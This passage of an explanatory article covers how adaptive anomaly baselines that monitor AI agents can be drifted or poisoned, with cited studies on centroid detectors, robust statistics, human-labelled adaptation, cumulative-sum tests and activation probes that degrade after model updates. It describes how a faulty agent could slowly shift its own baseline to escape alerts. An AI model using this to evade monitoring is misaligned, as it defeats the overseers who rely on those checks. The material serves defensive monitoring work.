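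This is the worst case, because ordinary observations fall on both sides of the baseline and mostly cancel out. The calculation also assumes that the monitor doesn't re-estimate the standard deviation. A defender can still work out the worst-case number of steps for any such baseline by dividing the distance by the product of the learning rate and the limit. With a learning rate of 0.1%, the same movement would take 3,334 steps.

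Under this rule, if legitimate work suddenly jumps to 5 standard deviations above the baseline and stays there, the monitor excludes every new observation from the baseline and keeps flagging the work indefinitely. It can still absorb a large change into the baseline, even a harmful one, if the change happens slowly.

Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved a general version of this result in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. Their detector averages past observations and flags anything more than a set radius from the average. If the average gives each new observation a fixed weight of 1/n, i observations can move it by up to i/n radii. The example above has n = 100 and a radius of 3 standard deviations, so 334 observations move the baseline 3.34 radii.

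If the detector weights all observations equally, each new one moves the baseline less than the one before. After i new observations, the baseline can have moved at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of observations at the start. Starting from 100 observations, moving it 10 standard deviations would take at least 2,700 more, and moving it 20 would take more than 78,000. But such a detector also adapts very slowly to legitimate change, which defeats the purpose of an adaptive baseline.

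### When the movement has a limit

Kloft and Laskov also showed that the baseline can't move far if most of the data are beyond the adversary's control. Let ν be the share of observations that the adversary supplies. At worst, each of these pushes the baseline outwards by r/n. If the baseline has already moved a distance D, each ordinary observation pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when νr = (1 − ν)D, so the expected movement never exceeds:

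D = r × ν / (1 − ν)

| Share of observations supplied by the adversary | Largest expected movement, with r = 3 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.16 standard deviations |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 50% | 3 |
| 77% | 10 |

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The adversary's share never exceeds ν.
- Ordinary observations are independent and come from a distribution that doesn't change.
- The average of that distribution is the original baseline.
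- The detector always accepts ordinary observations and learns from them.

A second proof drops the last assumption and instead assumes that operators track the false-alarm rate and, if it exceeds a set maximum, restore a safe earlier baseline and pause learning. It also assumes that ordinary observations are symmetrically distributed around their average. If the maximum is low, the limit on movement is almost the same as before. To estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for instance for 24 hours, before the detector learns from them.

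A test of the theory used 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. For one attack, the formula predicted that an adversary would need to supply 15.2% of the traffic to succeed. In simulation, the attack failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%. However, even a small shift in the baseline can be dangerous, because the attacks were only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the detector's limit.

The assumptions are hard to meet with AI agents. If a company keeps a separate baseline for each agent, a faulty agent supplies all the data for its own baseline, and the formula gives no limit. Pooling data from 20 equally active agents would reduce that agent's share to 5%. But pooling doesn't help if all 20 run the same model and an update changes them together.

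Legitimate work also changes, which breaks the assumption of an unchanging distribution. When users bring new work, false alarms rise, and the safe-state defence could then lead operators to restore the old baseline just as it goes out of date. The rule is still useful as a signal that someone should find out what changed.

### Baselines that resist outliers

A defender can also switch to statistics that a few extreme observations barely affect. Suppose an agent changes 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 files in five tasks, then 300 in a sixth. The mean rises from 12 to 60 and the standard deviation from about 3 to more than 100, so another task with 300 files would barely stand out. The median rises only from 12 to 13, and the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median) rises from 2 to 3.

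*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied a detector that watched traffic on a large research network in the United States. The detector found the few directions in which traffic across all the network's links varied most, and treated variation in those directions as normal. Operators retrained such detectors regularly, for example every week, after removing any anomalies. Someone who added extra traffic during training could make a later attack look like ordinary variation. With moderate amounts of added traffic, the detector began to perform almost as badly as random guessing.

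The improved version chose its directions using the median absolute deviation instead of the variance, and set its threshold using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than a bell curve. It was much more resistant to the added traffic, and its error rates were almost unchanged when nobody tampered with the data.

Robust statistics are an easy precaution, but they work by discounting the minority of the data, and legitimate new work also starts as a minority. A median doesn't move to a new level until about half the data are at that level, so a monitor with a robust baseline may flag a useful new practice for longer than one that uses an ordinary average. A robust baseline also offers little protection once most of the behaviour is unacceptable.

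### Asking people what is normal

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*, studied legitimate change directly. They point out that a detector trained only on normal data can't distinguish a harmless change from a real anomaly, so people have to label some of the new cases. Their system, OWAD, tries to keep that number small:

1. It converts the detector's scores into better-calibrated values and uses a statistical test to check whether recent values differ from earlier ones.
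2. If they do, it selects a small set of new observations that account for most of the difference.
3. People label these and remove any real anomalies.
4. The detector learns from the rest. The system restricts changes to the parts of the model that matter most for old behaviour that is still valid, so that the detector doesn't forget it.

Han and colleagues tried OWAD on computer logs from a Chinese power grid over 18 weeks. The table shows false alarms on three representative devices.

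| Device | Week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, fixed model | Week 18, after adapting in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | Not adapted |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 |

The causes were ordinary. On device B, the number of users and the use of a file-transfer service changed greatly. On device C, services started in a different order after a system update. An operator needed about half an hour to label and explain the roughly 200 log entries that OWAD selected for device A.

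These results show that a fixed baseline can quickly start to produce many false alarms, and that a little human labelling can remove most of them. But the test found no shift on device A, although its false alarms had risen more than fivefold. The grid trial also couldn't measure misses, because nobody knew which real anomalies the logs contained. In an experiment on a supercomputer's logs, where the anomalies were known, adapting cut false alarms from 2,404 to 1,491 and misses from 135 to 120.

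All three teams drew their evidence from network traffic and computer logs. None of them studied AI agents, whose work varies more and whose actions may take longer to label than a log entry.

### Adding up small deviations

A threshold for single observations is poor at detecting a small change that persists. The cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by adding up deviations over time. It works as follows:

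1. Fix a reference average, and express each new observation x as a number of standard deviations above it.
2. Subtract an allowance k, usually half the size of the shift that the test should detect.
3. Add the result to the running sum S. If the sum is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alert when S exceeds a limit h.

As a formula, starting from S₀ = 0:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Suppose k = 0.5 and h = 5, and each observation is an agent's average outgoing data for one day.

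| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation x | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Sum S | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 5.4 |

The test raises an alert on day 7, though no observation exceeded 2 standard deviations. A reviewer can roughly date the start of the change from the last time the sum was zero, and compare that date with release dates and rule changes.

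These settings produce a false alarm about once in 930 observations if nothing has changed and the observations are independent and follow a bell curve. A single-observation threshold of 3.07 standard deviations has about the same false-alarm rate. The next table compares the average delays of the two methods.

| Lasting rise in the average | Cumulative-sum test | Single-observation threshold |
|---|---|---|
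| 0.5 standard deviations | 38 observations | 197 observations |
| 1 | 10 | 52 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.1 |

The cumulative test is about five times faster for small shifts and slightly slower for large ones, so it makes sense to run both tests. The alarm budget also needs to include the false alarms. With 100 agents and one observation each per day, there would be about one false alarm every nine days. Real observations may depend on one another, as when a large project lasts two weeks, which would raise the false alarm rate.

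The test works best with a fixed reference. Suppose an agent's work drifts upwards by 0.003 standard deviations per observation. The adaptive baseline from the earlier example lags by about 0.3 standard deviations. That is less than the allowance of 0.5, so a test against that baseline would seldom raise an alert, however far the work drifted. Deviations from a fixed reference keep growing, so a test against one would probably raise an alert before the work had moved by 1 standard deviation. In the worst case for the running average, with every observation at the limit of 3, the fixed-reference test would raise an alert at the second observation.

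### When the agent's model changes

A new version of the agent can suddenly make a monitor inaccurate, especially one that reads the model's activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that the model should refuse. Duan then updated the models without changing the probes, and tested 2,520 combinations of model, probe and update.

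| Type of update | Area under the ROC curve fell by at least 0.05 | Area fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely) | 1.9% of cases | None |
| Fine-tuning (further training on selected data) | 43% to 54%, depending on the method | 14% |

Across all updates, the larger drop occurred in 57% of cases with the personal-information probe and 8% of cases with the refusal probe, so a company can't infer from one working monitor that the others still work.

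The updated models usually still contained the information, but in a different form. Probes that Duan retrained on these models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. A repair that needed no labels also worked. Duan ran the same prompts through the old and new models, then calculated a mapping from the new activations back to the old ones. With this mapping, the original probe met Duan's standard for repair in all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was fairly lenient, requiring recovery of only half the lost area, but average recovery was often nearly complete.

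These were small models answering prompts, not agents carrying out tasks. The area under the curve also doesn't show whether an old threshold still suits the new model. If an update raised every score by the same amount, the area wouldn't change, but the old threshold would produce more false alarms. The company therefore has to check the threshold as well as the probe.

Gao notes that the confidence guarantee for a threshold doesn't cover a series of redeployments. If a company recalibrates every month, each time with a 5% risk of exceeding its false-alarm budget, the chance of exceeding it at least once in a year is 46%, assuming the risks are independent. A company can start with a stricter confidence level, but that requires more acceptable cases from each new version.

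### A frozen reference and slower learning

A company can keep a frozen copy of an approved baseline beside the adaptive one. The monitor checks individual actions against the adaptive baseline, so routine new work stops causing alerts. The cumulative-sum test compares recent behaviour with the frozen copy and raises an alert when the total change becomes large. Reviewers then examine one slow change as a whole instead of judging hundreds of actions that each look normal.

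The frozen copy needs to be replaced occasionally, or the monitor will keep flagging changes that people have already approved. But replacing it lets the baseline drift again, only more slowly. If reviewers accept a movement of 1 standard deviation in the same direction every quarter, the baseline moves by 10 standard deviations in two and a half years. Keeping the first reference and showing reviewers the total distance from it would at least make this drift visible.

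Limiting how fast the baseline can move gives people time to notice a change. In the running-average example, an agent that completes 50 tasks a day could move the baseline by 10 standard deviations in a week. With a cap of 0.25 standard deviations a week, that would take 40 weeks. But a cap doesn't limit how far the baseline can eventually move, so it protects the company only if someone checks within that time. A cap also causes false alarms when legitimate work changes faster than the cap allows. If the work moves by 1 standard deviation a week, it will be 3 standard deviations ahead of the capped baseline after four weeks, and the monitor will flag about half of it.

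### Sign-off and limits that don't learn

The most direct defence is to have a person approve what the baseline learns, because a person can find out why behaviour changed. But someone who approves an update every Friday may soon do so without reading it. Showing reviewers only the observations that explain most of the change, as OWAD does, gives them less to read. The company can also test each proposed baseline on a fixed set of unacceptable actions. If an action that used to raise an alert no longer does, the update should wait until someone has explained why.

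The same check works for rules that operators write to quiet alerts. Each rule could have an owner and an expiry date, and the company could review a sample of the actions whose alerts the rule silenced. A rule that made sense for one project would then be less likely to stay in force across the company after the project ended.

Limits based on what an agent is authorised to do stay the same until a person deliberately changes them. A rule against sending passwords to outsiders, for example, still applies however often an agent breaks it. When auto mode's monitor treats one earlier approval as standing permission, it has much the same effect as a baseline that infers consent from past behaviour. Fixed limits avoid this problem, but they cover only the dangers somebody thought of, so a learned baseline is still useful as a second check.

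### The cost to legitimate novelty

One objection is that every defence against slow harmful change also delays the acceptance of legitimate new behaviour. This is unavoidable if the monitor observes only behaviour, because it cannot delay a harmful change without also delaying a harmless one that looks identical.

Other records can often distinguish them. Device C's false alarms began with a system update that somebody must have scheduled. If operators record such changes where reviewers can see them, one review may resolve thousands of alerts. This can save a lot of review time. After device B's detector adapted, it raised 1,524 fewer false alarms in week 18. At five minutes each, those alerts would have taken 127 hours to review.

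The delay also doesn't have to stop work when actions are easy to undo. The company can reserve the slowest learning for irreversible actions, where wrongly accepting a new practice does the most damage.

The objection is strongest for gradual, unrecorded changes that are legitimate, where a company has to choose between extra alerts and a greater risk of accepting something harmful. An agent whose work changes completely every week may never have a useful baseline. If the baseline updates slowly, nearly everything will look unusual, but if it updates fast enough to keep up, the monitor will treat almost anything that continues for a few days as normal. For such an agent, the company has to rely mainly on authorisation limits.
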